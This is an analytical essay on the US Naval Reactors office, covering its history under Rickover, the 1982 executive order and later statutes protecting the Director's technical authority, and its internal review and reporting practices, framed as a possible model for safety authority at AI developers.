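# Naval Reactors as a Model of Lasting Independent Technical Authority

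## What Naval Reactors does and what technical authority means

Naval Reactors (NR) is the United States government office responsible for every nuclear reactor that powers a Navy ship. It directs their design, sets the rules for building and repairing them, trains the sailors who run them and disposes of the spent fuel. Hyman Rickover, then a Navy captain and later an admiral, built the office from 1948 and ran it until 1982. NR is part of both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and one Director heads both halves. The office reports no reactor accident in its history, and it kept its powers after Rickover left.

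One question is why that record held. Another is which parts of the Navy's arrangement AI developers, the companies that train and release the most capable AI models, could adopt without a similar law. These companies also employ people to judge whether a product is safe, but no statute gives those people anything like the standing that Naval Reactors has in federal law.

### How a reactor drives a ship

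A naval reactor is a heat source for a steam engine. Splitting uranium atoms heats the fuel in the core, and water carries the heat away. The US Navy uses pressurized-water reactors, which keep the water that cools the core separate from the water that makes the steam. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), the official name for Naval Reactors together with its laboratories, shipyards and schools, describes two closed loops. In the primary loop, pumps push water through the core under enough pressure to stop it boiling. That water then passes through a steam generator, where its heat crosses a watertight boundary into the secondary loop. The water there boils because it is at lower pressure, and the steam spins one set of turbines to turn the propellers and another to make electricity. The steam then condenses, and the water returns to the steam generator.

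Nothing in this cycle burns, so it doesn't need air. A diesel submarine has to surface or raise a snorkel to recharge its batteries, which run down within hours, while a nuclear submarine can stay submerged for about as long as its food lasts.

Splitting uranium produces intensely radioactive fragments called fission products, which stay sealed inside the fuel during normal operation. Engineers usually use "reactor accident" to mean an event that damages the fuel badly enough to let them out. This can happen when the cooling fails, or when power surges faster than the water can remove the heat, as it did in 1961 at SL-1, a small Army reactor in Idaho, and in 1986 at Chernobyl.

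Cooling failures are the less intuitive danger because they can damage a reactor that is already shut down. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fission products already in the fuel keep decaying and giving off heat. After a long run at full power, this heat is about 6 or 7 percent of full power at the moment of shutdown, 1 to 2 percent an hour later, and around half a percent after a day. In a core that had been producing 100 megawatts, 1 percent is a megawatt, and that heat stays in the fuel if the water stops moving. In 1979, the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had been off for more than an hour when its fuel began to fail.

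A submarine crew cannot get away from such a problem, and it relies on the same reactor for air, fresh water and propulsion. However, NASA (2003), which compared the space shuttle program with two Navy safety programs, judged that the large margins and slow responses of naval reactors make it unlikely that a fault will quickly cause major damage. Faults on a shuttle, or elsewhere on a submarine, leave people much less time. The record may therefore be partly due to the reactor rather than the office, although the office chose the reactor. The office also sent a sodium-cooled design to sea in USS Seawolf. It replaced that reactor with a pressurized-water plant in 1960 after leaks in the steam generators, which were a hazard because sodium reacts violently with water.

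### How Rickover came to hold two posts

In 1946 Congress gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), sole responsibility for developing atomic energy. Because the Navy had the submarines and the AEC would have the reactors, neither could easily build a nuclear submarine alone. That year the Navy sent Rickover and a few other officers and civilians to the atomic laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Rickover was an engineering officer who had run the electrical section of the Navy's ship design bureau during the war.

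Rickover returned in 1947 convinced that building a nuclear submarine was now an engineering job rather than a research topic. Yang writes in *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy* that the Navy made him a special assistant with no staff and no authority. The AEC wanted its Argonne laboratory to study the options first and told General Electric to put less emphasis on the Navy's work.

Rickover fought this by drafting a letter, which the Chief of Naval Operations signed, stating that the Navy needed a nuclear submarine. When the AEC still refused an equal partnership, he drafted a threat that the Navy would hire industry by itself, and within 48 hours he had supporting letters from the secretaries of the Navy and of Defense. The AEC gave way. The Navy created its nuclear power branch on August 4, 1948, and put Rickover in charge of it. In February 1949 he also became head of the AEC's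 Naval Reactors Branch, according to *History of Naval Reactors*, an alumni association's account. Yang explains that if the AEC refused him something, he could reply that it was a priority for the Navy, and if the Navy refused, he could reply that it was a priority for the AEC.

Rickover wanted the double post so that he could get a submarine built over the objections of two bureaucracies. Its value as protection for safety decisions was a by-product. The double post achieved its original purpose. USS Nautilus, the first nuclear submarine, got under way in January 1955, less than seven years after the branch began.

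Rickover retired on January 31, 1982. The next day President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344, which keeps Naval Reactors in place and which Congress later wrote into law. Seven admirals have led the office since. Its civilian parent agency has changed three times, and the civilian half of the office now belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-autonomous part of the Department of Energy.

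### The office today

According to the Department of Energy's April 2026 budget request, *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the office is responsible for 96 reactor plants. These include the plants of 66 submarines, 11 aircraft carriers, and three research and training platforms.

A small headquarters directs a very large workforce. In 2003, NASA counted about 380 people at headquarters, including 300 engineers, and another 240 in field offices at laboratories, shipyards and contractors. The program still describes its headquarters staff as small, and the budget is consistent with that. Of the $2.39 billion that the Department of Energy requested for 2027, about $72 million is for "program direction", which covers federal staff and oversight. The Naval Nuclear Laboratory, a government-owned, contractor-operated organization that works only for this program, employs more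 than 8,000 people, according to Mueller, Gang and Petit (2026), in *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report*. Six shipyards, two private and four public, build or service the ships with some 70,000 employees, though far from all of them work on reactors.

Naval Reactors also trains future operators, who spend 24 weeks in the classroom at Nuclear Power School in South Carolina and another 24 weeks learning on a working reactor, either on land or aboard a retired submarine moored as a training ship. By the end of 2024, more than 158,000 people had qualified. Rickover started the practice of interviewing officer candidates in person, and the current Director told a Senate subcommittee that he still interviews hundreds of them (*Statement of Admiral William Houston*, 2026).

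The Navy half of Naval Reactors is part of the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which is moving roughly 70 percent of its functions and workforce to new acquisition organizations in 2026. That half's place in the Navy may change as a result, but the Navy has not said publicly what the reorganization means for Naval Reactors.

### Technical authority

Technical authority is the power to set technical requirements and to approve or refuse departures from them. Suppose a shipyard discovers that a valve it has just installed is slightly thinner than the drawing allows. The submarine sails in three weeks, and a new valve takes four months. Whoever holds technical authority decides whether the installed valve is good enough.

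Advice is weaker than technical authority. In the shuttle program, as NASA described it in 2003, the directors of engineering, flight crews and safety sat on the board that reviewed changes, where they could recommend against a change but not veto it. If the program manager overruled them, they could appeal to the head of their NASA center.

Managing a program is also different from holding technical authority, since it means trading cost, schedule and performance against each other. Under a Navy instruction that NASA quoted, program managers "select from among technically acceptable alternatives", and the technical authorities identify those alternatives. The manager of the submarine with the thin valve could choose between a repair and a replacement if engineers accepted both, but could not decide alone to sail with the valve as it was.

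The power to refuse departures from requirements is also much weaker if departures are routine. NASA admitted that its own requirements worked more like goals and that it did not expect projects to meet many of them, so program managers routinely signed waivers. The two Navy programs wrote achievable requirements and kept exceptions to a minimum.

### Four things that "independent" can mean

How independent Naval Reactors is depends a good deal on what "independent" means. Writers often call a safety authority independent without saying what it is independent of.

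Naval Reactors is only partly independent of its customer, the fleet, because its Director is normally a Navy admiral, although the Director's post in the Department of Energy gives the office a base outside the Navy. The Department of Energy has had a similar difficulty with its own nuclear sites. Its *Meeting Summary* (2003) of a safety board hearing lists as the board's first observation that the department was owner, customer and regulator at once, and that these roles sometimes competed. The Navy has the advantage that its crews live beside the reactors for years and have every reason to want them safe. Rickover worried more about the companies that Naval Reactors bought from. According to Yang's *Rickover's Lessons*, he told one of his on-site officers not to dine with the contractors, or even let their dogs make friends.

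Naval Reactors is less independent of schedule pressure than one might expect, because the Director is responsible for both delivering reactors and keeping them safe. There is some protection from that pressure below the Director. A senior official for reactor safety and analysis has no responsibility for any project's schedule or budget, and when NASA examined the program, the main contractors worked for a fixed fee with no bonuses for speed.

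Naval Reactors is the program itself, not an inspector independent of the builders. It prescribes and enforces its own standards. NASA described outside safety review of the reactors as limited to reviews by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian plants, and that commission's advisory committee on reactor safeguards.

Naval Reactors' independence from outside politics is harder to judge. An eight-year term allows a Director to stay through most changes of administration, but Congress approves the funding every year. Williams (2026), in *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, recalls that Rickover was deeply respected in Congress and "widely despised within the Navy and the defense industry". Rickover seems to have gained freedom from the Navy partly by depending on politicians.

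### Integrated and separate authority

The Navy assigns technical authority in two ways on the same submarine. For the reactor, it uses integrated authority, in which one office runs the program and is responsible for its safety. For the hull and the systems that keep the sea out, it uses separate authority, in which program managers must get approval from a technical office outside their program. Separate authority is part of SUBSAFE, the program that the Navy began after the loss of USS Thresher in 1963 to keep submarines watertight and able to surface. Naval Reactors does not run SUBSAFE. Sullivan (2003), the admiral who then led NAVSEA's ship design and engineering directorate, testified that his office was the authority for SUBSAFE's technical requirements.

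The two arrangements handle disagreement differently. Inside Naval Reactors, the technical sections involved either agree or record their dissent, and the Director decides. Under separate authority, the program manager and an engineer from the design directorate have to agree. If they can't, the dispute goes to someone above them both. For a new submarine, that is an assistant secretary of the Navy. NASA found that this seldom happened.

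Integrated and separate technical authority each have a decent argument in their favor. Rickover held that one identifiable person must be responsible, and under integrated authority nobody can claim that safety was another department's job. Its weakness is that no one else in the office can overrule a Director who gives in to schedule pressure. Separate authority guarantees a second signature from someone who is not responsible for the deadline. But decisions take longer, the engineers making them may know the work less well, and managers are tempted to leave safety to the people who sign for it.

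NASA's comparison found that Naval Reactors was organized more like the shuttle program than like SUBSAFE. Naval Reactors and the shuttle program both settled technical disputes largely within their own chains of command. The shuttle program lost the crews of Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, so putting a program and its safety under one head cannot be enough to produce a record like the Navy's.

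### Why one good record is hard to read

NASA chose the two Navy programs it studied because both were highly reliable. That is a sensible way to look for good practice, but it reveals little about what causes reliability, because it would have excluded an office that used all of Rickover's methods and still had a core meltdown.

Naval Reactors also uses its methods together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In 2003 it listed its distinguishing features, including central technical control, personal responsibility, internal checks, conservative designs, continual training and thorough testing. One could add a forgiving type of reactor, dedicated laboratories and crews under military discipline. Most of these date from the early years and have stayed in place, so there is almost no period when one was missing and the others were present. Accidents are rare in any case, and some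 of these features could have done a lot to prevent them while others did nothing.

Finally, most of the evidence comes from insiders. The testimony is from Directors and the history is from alumni. Williams, whose agency now houses the civilian half of the office, is a former submarine officer who counts Rickover among his heroes. NASA's comparison comes closer to an outside view, but a Naval Reactors official helped develop the descriptive chapters and signed to confirm their accuracy. Most of the technical requirements that NASA was describing are classified.

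## The law that keeps the office in place

The legal texts behind Naval Reactors' powers are public and short. The main one is Executive Order 12344 of February 1, 1982, which two statutes now keep in force. Before 1982, little about the office was written down. Admiral Kinnaird McKee, who succeeded Rickover, recalled in the Naval Historical Foundation's *ADM McKee Oral History* (2014) that its rules "had just evolved" and that the only organization chart he knew of was in Chinese.

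### How a forced retirement led to the order

Rickover had less job security than his successors have. He was 81 in late 1981, and The New York Review of Books reported that he stayed on duty through presidential waivers of the mandatory retirement age. The last waiver was due to expire on January 31, 1982, so his service could end without anyone dismissing him.

In the fall of 1981, Navy Secretary John Lehman recommended that Rickover retire, according to TIME's *Newest Sub, Oldest Sailor*. By November 18 the Pentagon had announced Reagan's decision to replace him, according to The Press' *Admiral retired* (1981).

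Veterans of the office disagreed about who could have fired Rickover. Ted Rockwell, once his technical director, held in a letter included in Atomic Insights' *Admiral Rickover's Final Testimony to Congress* that only the President could, because Rickover was formally an Atomic Energy Commission official with extra duties in the Navy. McKee believed that the Secretaries of Defense and Energy had to act together. McKee is probably the better guide, since Rockwell had left in 1964 and the commission was gone by 1975. But the rule was unwritten, and because insiders remembered it differently, it offered little protection.

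In a 1998 speech, the Naval Submarine League's *In Honor of Admiral Hyman George Rickover*, Admiral James Watkins described how the rules came to be written. He was commanding the Pacific Fleet when the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, called him back to Washington to arrange the handover from Rickover. Watkins recruited Bill Wegner, Rickover's retired deputy. Before drafting anything, the two men consulted Senator Henory Jackson, Representative Melvin Price and other members of the Armed Services Committees, many of whom had once sat on Congress's joint committee on atomic energy. Rickover refused to discuss the handover with either man because that would have looked like consent to his removal. But his public attacks on the administration helped. Watkins said the administration was by then "ready to sign almost anything" to get the handover done.

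McKee remembered a harder fight over the charter. Lehman had agreed that it would be law before McKee took the job, and its supporters quietly attached it to an unrelated bill about captured German war art, but lobbyists for defense companies killed the amendment. The two companies that built nuclear ships, Electric Boat and Newport News, had fought Rickover for years over cost claims, and McKee thought they saw his departure as a chance to make the office "more like the rest of the Navy". Lehman then offered an executive order as a fallback, which McKee accepted on condition that he could keep seeking a statute.

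Watkins said that he and Wegner aimed for an order from the start because time was short, which doesn't quite match the other account. Both men were speaking at least 16 years later, and each gave himself a large part. They agree on the purpose, which the order's opening sentence gives as "preserving the basic structure, policies, and practices" of the program. People loyal to the office wrote the order largely to stop others from changing the office after Rickover left, not in response to an accident.

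### What the order gives the Director

The order (Reagan Library, 1982) has ten short sections. Section 2 puts one person in charge of both the Navy and Energy Department units. The Director must have a "technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion", which rules out a political ally who has never worked on reactors, though the order sets no minimum for either. A civilian or a retired officer could hold the post, but so far the Navy has always supplied a four-star admiral.

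The two Secretaries appoint the Director for eight years, with the President's approval. Under Section 4, a Navy officer who gets the job "shall be nominated for the grade of Admiral". The Senate has to confirm that rank, so it has a say in who becomes Director, although the order doesn't mention this role.

Most of the order lists the Director's responsibilities. In the Navy, the Director supervises "all technical aspects" of nuclear propulsion, from research and design through testing, operating procedures and repair to disposal. In both departments, the Director is responsible for reactor safety, including "prescribing and enforcing standards and regulations".

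The order also requires the Navy to get the Director's agreement when selecting, training and assigning the government personnel who supervise, operate or maintain its reactors. A fleet commander who is short of officers therefore cannot fill a gap in a reactor department with whoever is free.

In the Navy, the Director reports directly to the Chief of Naval Operations and has direct access to the Secretary of the Navy. The 1982 order ranked the post much lower in the Department of Energy, as a Deputy Assistant Secretary reporting through an Assistant Secretary, but also gave the Director direct access to the Secretary of Energy. The Director also has direct access to everyone who operates or maintains the plants, so they can report bad news without going through their commanders first. The order does not give the Director the right to go to the President or Congress.

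### What the order leaves out

The order gives the Director responsibility, but a reader has to infer the power to refuse. The words "veto" and "independent" do not appear, and "authority" occurs only once, in the opening formula, where it refers to the President's own. If the thin valve described earlier belonged to the reactor plant, the Director's duty to enforce standards would imply a right to reject it. But the Director reports to the Chief of Naval Operations, and the order names nobody to settle a deadlock if that officer wants the submarine to sail anyway, whereas disputes over the hull have a set route to a higher official.

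The order also guarantees no budget, and it provides for no outside inspection of the office.

The Secretaries can remove a Director without cause. Executive Order 12344 does not list grounds for removal, whereas the law that created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists the grounds on which a President may remove a commissioner, such as neglect of duty. The Secretaries could end a Director's term because they disliked a safety decision, and they would not have to give a reason.

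### Ending a term takes two Secretaries

Section 3 of the order protects the Director by allowing the Secretary of Energy and the Secretary of the Navy to end a term early only "with mutual concurrence". Suppose a Director keeps an aircraft carrier in port over a suspect pump, and the Navy Secretary wants a Director who will let it sail. The Navy Secretary would have to persuade the Secretary of Energy, who has no carrier to deploy and whose department would share the blame for a reactor accident. Rickover had used skill to play two bureaucracies off against each other, and the order gives his successors part of that advantage by rule.

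Requiring both Secretaries to agree gives a Director much weaker protection against a President. The President can dismiss either Secretary, so a President who wanted to remove a Director could ask both to agree and replace whichever one refused. That would take time and attract attention, which might be enough to discourage it.

Both Secretaries must also agree to extend a Director's term, so either one can stop a Director from staying past eight years. This would make it hard for anyone to repeat Rickover's three decades in the job.

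### From order to statute

An executive order is a President's instruction to the executive branch, and any later President can normally revoke it with a signature. A President could have revoked Executive Order 12344 that way for its first 32 months. On October 19, 1984, the annual defense authorization act became law. Under its one-sentence provision on Naval Reactors, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Title 50*, the order's provisions "shall remain in force until changed by law".

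The last four words mean that the President cannot change the order alone. Both houses must pass a bill, and either the President must sign it or two-thirds of each house must vote to override a veto. If a President issued a new order abolishing the eight-year term, it would conflict with an act of Congress, and the act would normally prevail. A President might still argue that the Constitution allows the removal of any executive official regardless of statute, and the 1984 sentence cannot settle that question.

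Congress could undo the protection with one line in a long defense bill, which is roughly how it enacted the protection. Watkins credited Mel Greer, a House Appropriations aide who had trained at Naval Reactors, with helping to steer it through. According to McKee, Lehman was surprised that it passed.

In 1999 Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration and placed the Energy half of Naval Reactors inside it. The Director became one of the agency's deputy administrators, who reports through its Administrator but keeps direct access to the Secretary of Energy. Under the U.S. Code, the deputies for weapons programs and for nonproliferation work "subject to the authority, direction, and control of the Administrator". The section on Naval Reactors, 50 U.S.C. 2406, omits that phrase and assigns the Director every function under the 1982 order.

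A general rule elsewhere in the chapter puts all the agency's officers under the Administrator's direction. But Section 2406 keeps the order in force "notwithstanding any other provision of this chapter", so the order should take precedence where it conflicts with the general rule.

Congress added two related rules in 2000. One stops the Secretary of Energy from abolishing or merging the agency's units, except as another section allows. The other forbids anyone to hold one post inside the agency and another elsewhere in the Department of Energy, with an exception for the Director's position. Read literally, this ban covers only posts within the Energy Department, so it would not have applied to the Director's Navy job even without the exception. The exception seems to be an added precaution to protect the Director's dual role.

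The latest change to the law moved the 1984 sentence but did not change the Director's powers. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), Public Law 119-60, became law on December 18, 2025. It repealed the sentence at 50 U.S.C. 2511 and reenacted it word for word in the part of the code on the armed forces, where it is now 10 U.S.C. 6102, as Counsel Stack's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* shows. Congress moved a whole body of atomic defense law at the same time.

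The 2025 act also has a general clause that keeps earlier orders by the Secretary of Energy and the nuclear security Administrator in effect until the President or another authorized official revokes them "in accordance with law". That clause would give Naval Reactors little protection, but Executive Order 12344 doesn't depend on it because it is a President's order. Section 6102 and the 1999 act separately keep it in effect.

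The recodification still needs some cleanup. The 1999 act, for instance, defined the order by citing the 1984 provision. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill includes technical amendments to the recodification.

### How long Directors have served

The law promises eight years, and most Directors have served about that long. The dates below come mainly from *History of Naval Reactors*.

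| Director | In office | Approximate length | How the tenure ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinnaird McKee | February 1982 to October 1988 | 6 years 9 months | Retired early by choice |
| Bruce DeMars | 1988 to 1996 | 8 years | Full term |
| Frank Bowman | 1996 to 2004 | 8 years | Full term |
| Kirkland Donald | 2004 to 2012 | 8 years | Full term |
| John Richardson | 2012 to 2015 | 3 years | Became Chief of Naval Operations |
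| James Caldwell | 2015 to January 2024 | Just over 8 years | Successor confirmed late |
| William Houston | January 2024 to present | | In office |

The six completed tenures average seven years. In his last week on duty, Rickover complained to Congress that the top military people in the Defense Department "change jobs every two years". McKee did not finish his term but still worked under three Navy Secretaries.

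There is no public sign that the Secretaries have ever used their power to dismiss a Director, and the two early departures came about in other ways. McKee decided early on that DeMars should succeed him and encouraged the Navy to keep DeMars available. He then retired about 15 months early, partly to have DeMars in place before the 1988 presidential election. The order does not mention an outgoing Director choosing a successor, but a Director who can time a retirement has some influence over the choice.

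Richardson's case raises more doubt about how well a protected term works. An eight-year term does less to protect a Director's independence if the Director hopes for promotion, because an admiral who wants to lead the Navy has a reason not to annoy it. Nothing public suggests that Richardson was lenient, but the order does not bar a Director from moving to a higher post.

Caldwell seems to have stayed the extra months because of a dispute unrelated to reactors. Senator Tommy Tuberville's block on all military promotions held up Houston's May 2023 nomination, and the Senate took about six months to act, according to Defense Daily's *Houston Confirmed By Senate To Lead Naval Reactors*. The U.S. Navy's *Secretary Del Toro Presides Over Naval Reactors Change of Command* (2024) records that Houston took over on January 10, 2024.

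### The reorganizations of 2025 and 2026

The new organizations taking over much of NAVSEA's work answer to "portfolio acquisition executives", each responsible for one broad area. The title of Seapower's *Vice Adm. Douglas L. Williams Relieves Vice Adm. Johnny Wolfe Jr* (2026) shows that the office for submarine-launched missiles carried the new label by June 2026, so the change has reached at least one specialized office whose work goes aboard submarines. In November, acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao chose an executive for surface ships, according to Seapower's *Acting SECNAV Appoints Rear Adm. Jonathan Rucker to Lead PAE Maritime* (2026).

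The Navy has announced no such change for Naval Reactors. The 1982 order does not mention NAVSEA, and it requires a direct line to the Chief of Naval Operations "in addition to any other organizational assignments", so the Navy could probably move the staff to a different command without breaking the law. The Navy could not put a portfolio executive in charge of supervising reactor design or procurement, because the order requires the Secretary to assign those to the Director.

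Turnover at the top of the Navy may matter more than its formal organization. Cao's predecessor, John Phelan, started a reorganization that the Navy later reversed, DefenseScoop reported in 2026. An acting Secretary generally has the powers of the office, so someone the Senate never confirmed for that job can give one of the two approvals needed to remove a Director.

### Signs that the law has mattered

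The best evidence that the statute has stopped anyone is one remark by McKee. He told the Naval Historical Foundation that political appointees in the Clinton administration tried to change parts of the program soon after they arrived, "but they ran up against the law". He didn't explain what they wanted to change. He had left the office more than four years before they tried, and he had campaigned for the law himself, so his account is plausible but weak evidence.

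In 1982, soon after McKee became Director, a retired associate of Rickover's proposed to the Secretary of Energy that he chair a group of advisers to oversee Naval Reactors. The Secretary, who had no technical background, asked McKee what he thought. McKee could have cited the new order, but instead he told the Secretary to find another officer if he had no confidence in him. McKee was also refusing outside scrutiny, and people outside the office can't easily tell whether a Director is defending sound technical judgment or avoiding supervision.

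Congress's own auditors got a warmer reception. When junior staff from the General Accounting Office arrived to investigate reactor safety, McKee thought that few of them knew enough to evaluate the answers. He arranged a Saturday course for their senior colleagues that ended with a trip to sea in a Trident submarine. The auditors probably understood reactors better afterwards, but they may also have been less detached.

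Naval Reactors had support in Congress before the statute. Duncan, in *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy*, credits Rickover's success partly to machinery that worked extremely well and partly to backing from Congress and the press. McKee had firm allies in both parties, including Jackson and the Republican senator John Warner. He could not remember anyone in Congress telling him he had asked for too much money.

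Other laws that Rickover cared about did not survive. In his last testimony he listed several that Congress had passed to control what defense contractors charged. Congress cut off funding for the Renegotiation Board, which recovered excess profits, in 1979 and for the Cost Accounting Standards Board in 1980. Soon afterwards it repealed the profit limits in an older act. Rickover blamed contractors' lobbyists for much of this. Both boards were established by statute, but that didn't protect them once Congress lost interest. Naval Reactors also had supporters on the committees that wrote its law and funded the office.

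The order protects only its own provisions. When Congress required experience in a joint post, one shared with the other services, for promotion to admiral, McKee obtained an exemption for nuclear-trained officers, and DeMars kept it. By 2000 the exemption had ended, and the Navy was shortening officers' time in nuclear ships to make room for joint posts. McKee thought this was a serious mistake. The exemption had never been part of the order, and the Director's formal powers did not change when it ended.

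The legal texts establish those formal powers, but they do not record how often a Director has refused the Navy something it badly wanted. A Director could meet every requirement of the order without ever refusing anything.

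## How technical decisions are made inside Naval Reactors

The fullest public account of how Naval Reactors makes decisions comes from the visiting team that produced NASA's 2003 comparison. The team met the office's staff five times, for about 25 hours in all. The meetings were an overview briefing, a planning session, a seminar on the Challenger accident and two classified discussions.

The visitors saw more of SUBSAFE firsthand than of Naval Reactors. According to NASA (2002), the first volume of the comparison, they spent a week watching Navy auditors in Groton, Connecticut, then visited the submarine builder Electric Boat and the Portsmouth Naval Shipyard. The list of meetings with Naval Reactors includes no shipyard visit and no chance to watch staff argue over a real decision, so the account of the office's procedures is mostly what its staff told them.

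Storm Kauffman, the head of Naval Reactors' reactor safety section, signed to confirm the account's accuracy, so its praise is probably a little less reliable. The less flattering findings are more credible because he confirmed those too, and some of them concern the limits of his own section's power.

### One change, from laboratory to Director

If engineers at one of the program's laboratories want to use a new material for a coolant pump seal, they need approval from headquarters. NASA described the approval process in detail.

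The laboratory engineers write a recommendation, and experts in related fields at the laboratory review it. The engineers may not check with headquarters first to find out which answer it would prefer. If a colleague disagrees, the recommendation must include the objection and the reasons for not following it. An objection about reactor safety must also go to the laboratory's general manager.

At headquarters the recommendation goes to the "cognizant engineer", the person responsible for that kind of pump. This engineer is on the lowest of four levels, under a group head, a section head and the Director. The engineer asks for comments, consults more experienced colleagues, decides whether to approve the seal and writes the reply.

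Before the reply goes out, the engineer sends copies around headquarters, a step the staff call "tissuing", with one list of people who must concur and another of people who only need to know. For the seal, the first list might include the sections for fluid systems, materials and water chemistry, as well as the project officer for the affected ships. Anyone on the second list can ask to join the first or suggest someone the engineer forgot, so it's hard to leave out a colleague who might object.

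Everyone who concurs must be satisfied that a change is sound in their own discipline and that it is a good idea overall. A materials expert who finds the material of a new seal sound but sees that sailors couldn't replace the seal at sea should therefore object.

The Director gets a pink copy at the same time as the reviewers. If the Director has a question, the letter goes on "hold" until the author, usually with the section head, has cleared it with the Director. The Director can also bring in more reviewers.

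If two engineers can't settle a disagreement, their section heads try. If that fails too, whoever still disagrees writes a dissent. The Director discusses the proposal and the dissent with the staff, then either orders more analysis or decides. If the letter changes substantially, the author must go back to everyone who has already agreed to it or start again with a new pink copy. Headquarters expects the laboratory or shipyard that receives the letter to object if the answer looks technically wrong.

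The staff do all of this on paper. They may not take official action by email, and they must write up any phone call where they exchange official information. Urgent equipment problems follow a quicker route but still need a written record and the same reviews. If a change affects how sailors operate the plant, a section that includes officers who recently served at sea must concur. A ship may try a new procedure before the rest of the fleet gets it.

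Concurrence lets each section delay a change and force the Director to look at it, but not block it permanently. Its main benefit may be that it makes objecting an ordinary part of the job. An engineer who has doubts about the seal doesn't have to interrupt a meeting or go over anyone's head, because the letter can't be sent until the engineer has recorded an opinion on the form.

The process could also become a formality in which everyone signs. Admiral Frank Bowman, the Director in 2003, said he was uncomfortable when he heard no differing opinions on an important decision, and the office makes managers responsible for challenging a proposal that nobody opposes. But NASA gave no figures for how many letters went on hold, how many dissents engineers wrote or how often the Director agreed with them. Those numbers would be the best evidence of whether the process changes decisions.

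### How problems reach the Director

About 25 section heads at headquarters reported directly to the Director in 2003. With the heads of field offices and contractors, the total was about 40. A manager with that many direct reports can't supervise each of them closely, but bad news reaches the manager through very few people.

Much of the Director's information came by letter. The heads of field offices and their technical assistants wrote to the Director every two weeks, as did the contractors' general managers. Many managers one level down wrote every four weeks. Captains of nuclear ships wrote quarterly, or monthly during maintenance. The heads of field offices and contractors also spoke privately with the Director at least every two weeks.

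These channels are direct but not secret. Letter writers had to discuss each issue with the headquarters engineers responsible for it, and when someone took a problem straight to the Director, the line managers heard about it too. NASA had an anonymous reporting system for its own staff as a last resort, but the NASA team described nothing like it at Naval Reactors. The office relies on people being willing to report bad news under their own names. It helps that headquarters staff wear civilian clothes whatever their rank, because this makes it easier for an ensign to contradict a captain who knows less about a subject such as materials.

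The Director also has people on site who don't work for the builder. In 2003 there were about 70 at each of the two laboratories and between 6 and 20 at each shipyard. The shipyard representatives watch work unannounced on any of the three daily shifts, and they can stop an unsafe operation. Senior headquarters staff run the on-site offices and often return to Washington for the top jobs, which gives them a reason to stay loyal to headquarters. A resident who spends years at one shipyard could still grow too close to it.

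Headquarters engineers take part in audits. The person who wrote a requirement goes to see whether a shipyard can follow it, which a professional auditor with a checklist might not be able to judge. Every two years, about 20 senior staff evaluate each nuclear shipyard and training site, and the Director presents the findings. The site must first list its own weaknesses, and the evaluators mark it down for any it missed, which gives managers a good reason to admit faults.

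When a shipyard tests a new reactor plant, a joint test group approves the procedures and results. The group has a member from the shipyard, the ship's crew, the design laboratory and the local Naval Reactors office, and its decisions must be unanimous. The shipyard, which has the most to lose from a delay, therefore cannot outvote the crew, who will live beside the reactor. The Director must personally authorize the first start of the chain reaction, after a headquarters team has examined the crew.

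The main contractors receive fixed fees, which removes one motive for cutting corners. But shipbuilding contracts did include rewards and penalties for cost and schedule, so the resident representatives and the unanimous test groups are probably more important at the shipyards.

### Reporting small problems

Naval Reactors asks ships and sites to report any departure from normal operating conditions, including mistakes in training and paperwork. The report describes what happened and how the ship or site will prevent a repeat. Headquarters engineers review it, other sites receive it so they can check for the same problem, and the Director gets a copy.

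The office grades problems in three orders of severity:

- **First order:** an "incident". The ship's captain or the head of the site must write directly to the Director, and headquarters gets involved every time.
- **Second order:** a near miss. It typically gets a formal management review, and headquarters joins in some cases.
- **Third order:** a deficiency. The site normally handles it, though the Director can step in.

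Sites must also investigate events too minor for a formal report. They gather everyone involved as soon as possible and establish the facts before discussing causes. NASA reported that these meetings were meant to find facts, not to assign blame.

The reasoning is that small faults, left alone, add up to large ones. In a course for future captains, one instructor talks about megacuries of radioactivity and the next about picocuries, which are a billion billion times smaller. The lesson is that a crew that worries about picocuries won't have to deal with megacuries. This is plausible for leaks, sloppy maintenance and poor training, which give plenty of warning. It is less convincing for hidden design flaws that give no warning before they cause serious trouble. The office relies on testing and separate analyses by different groups to find those flaws.

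### How the Director chooses people

Concurrence works only if engineers are willing to dissent, and Directors have closely controlled who those engineers are. The Director interviews every candidate for an engineering job at headquarters, as well as the officers who apply to run reactors at sea. New headquarters engineers commit to five years and spend six months of that at a reactor school.

Rickover's deputy manager from 1960 to 1963 described the interviews in a 1992 article published by the U.S. Naval Institute. Three staff members questioned each candidate and could not compare notes until each had written a separate assessment. Rickover then held his own interview and decided. The rule against comparing notes has the same purpose as the rule that laboratories may not consult headquarters before making a recommendation. Both rules make people write down their own opinions before they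 know what the boss or a colleague thinks.

Rickover usually accepted a favorable consensus among the three interviewers, but not always. All three once approved a young officer for his apparent dedication to the Navy, and Rickover then found out that the officer spent his weekends in Boston selling stocks and bonds.

The interviews could also reveal problems that didn't appear in the Navy's written evaluations. The personnel bureau nominated an aviator with outstanding evaluations to train as second-in-command of the nuclear carrier Enterprise. All three interviewers thought him dull and unqualified, and the deputy discovered that the aviator had never qualified to take charge of a ship's bridge. When the deputy called the captain who had rated the man outstanding, the captain admitted that he had seen little of him and thought poorly of what he had seen, but hadn't wanted to spoil a good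 record.

Many officers objected to this power. A submariner whom Rickover turned down would probably never command a nuclear submarine, and Rickover had never commanded any submarine himself. He kept the interviews by arguing that they were necessary for safety. Officers had to train on the Atomic Energy Commission's reactors before they could serve on a nuclear ship, and Rickover was responsible to the commission for those reactors.

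The former deputy was proud of the process and gave examples but no results, so his article doesn't establish that the interviews picked better people. The interviews may have favored people who speak frankly, as he believed, but one person choosing the whole staff may also choose people who think alike.

### The safety section has no veto of its own

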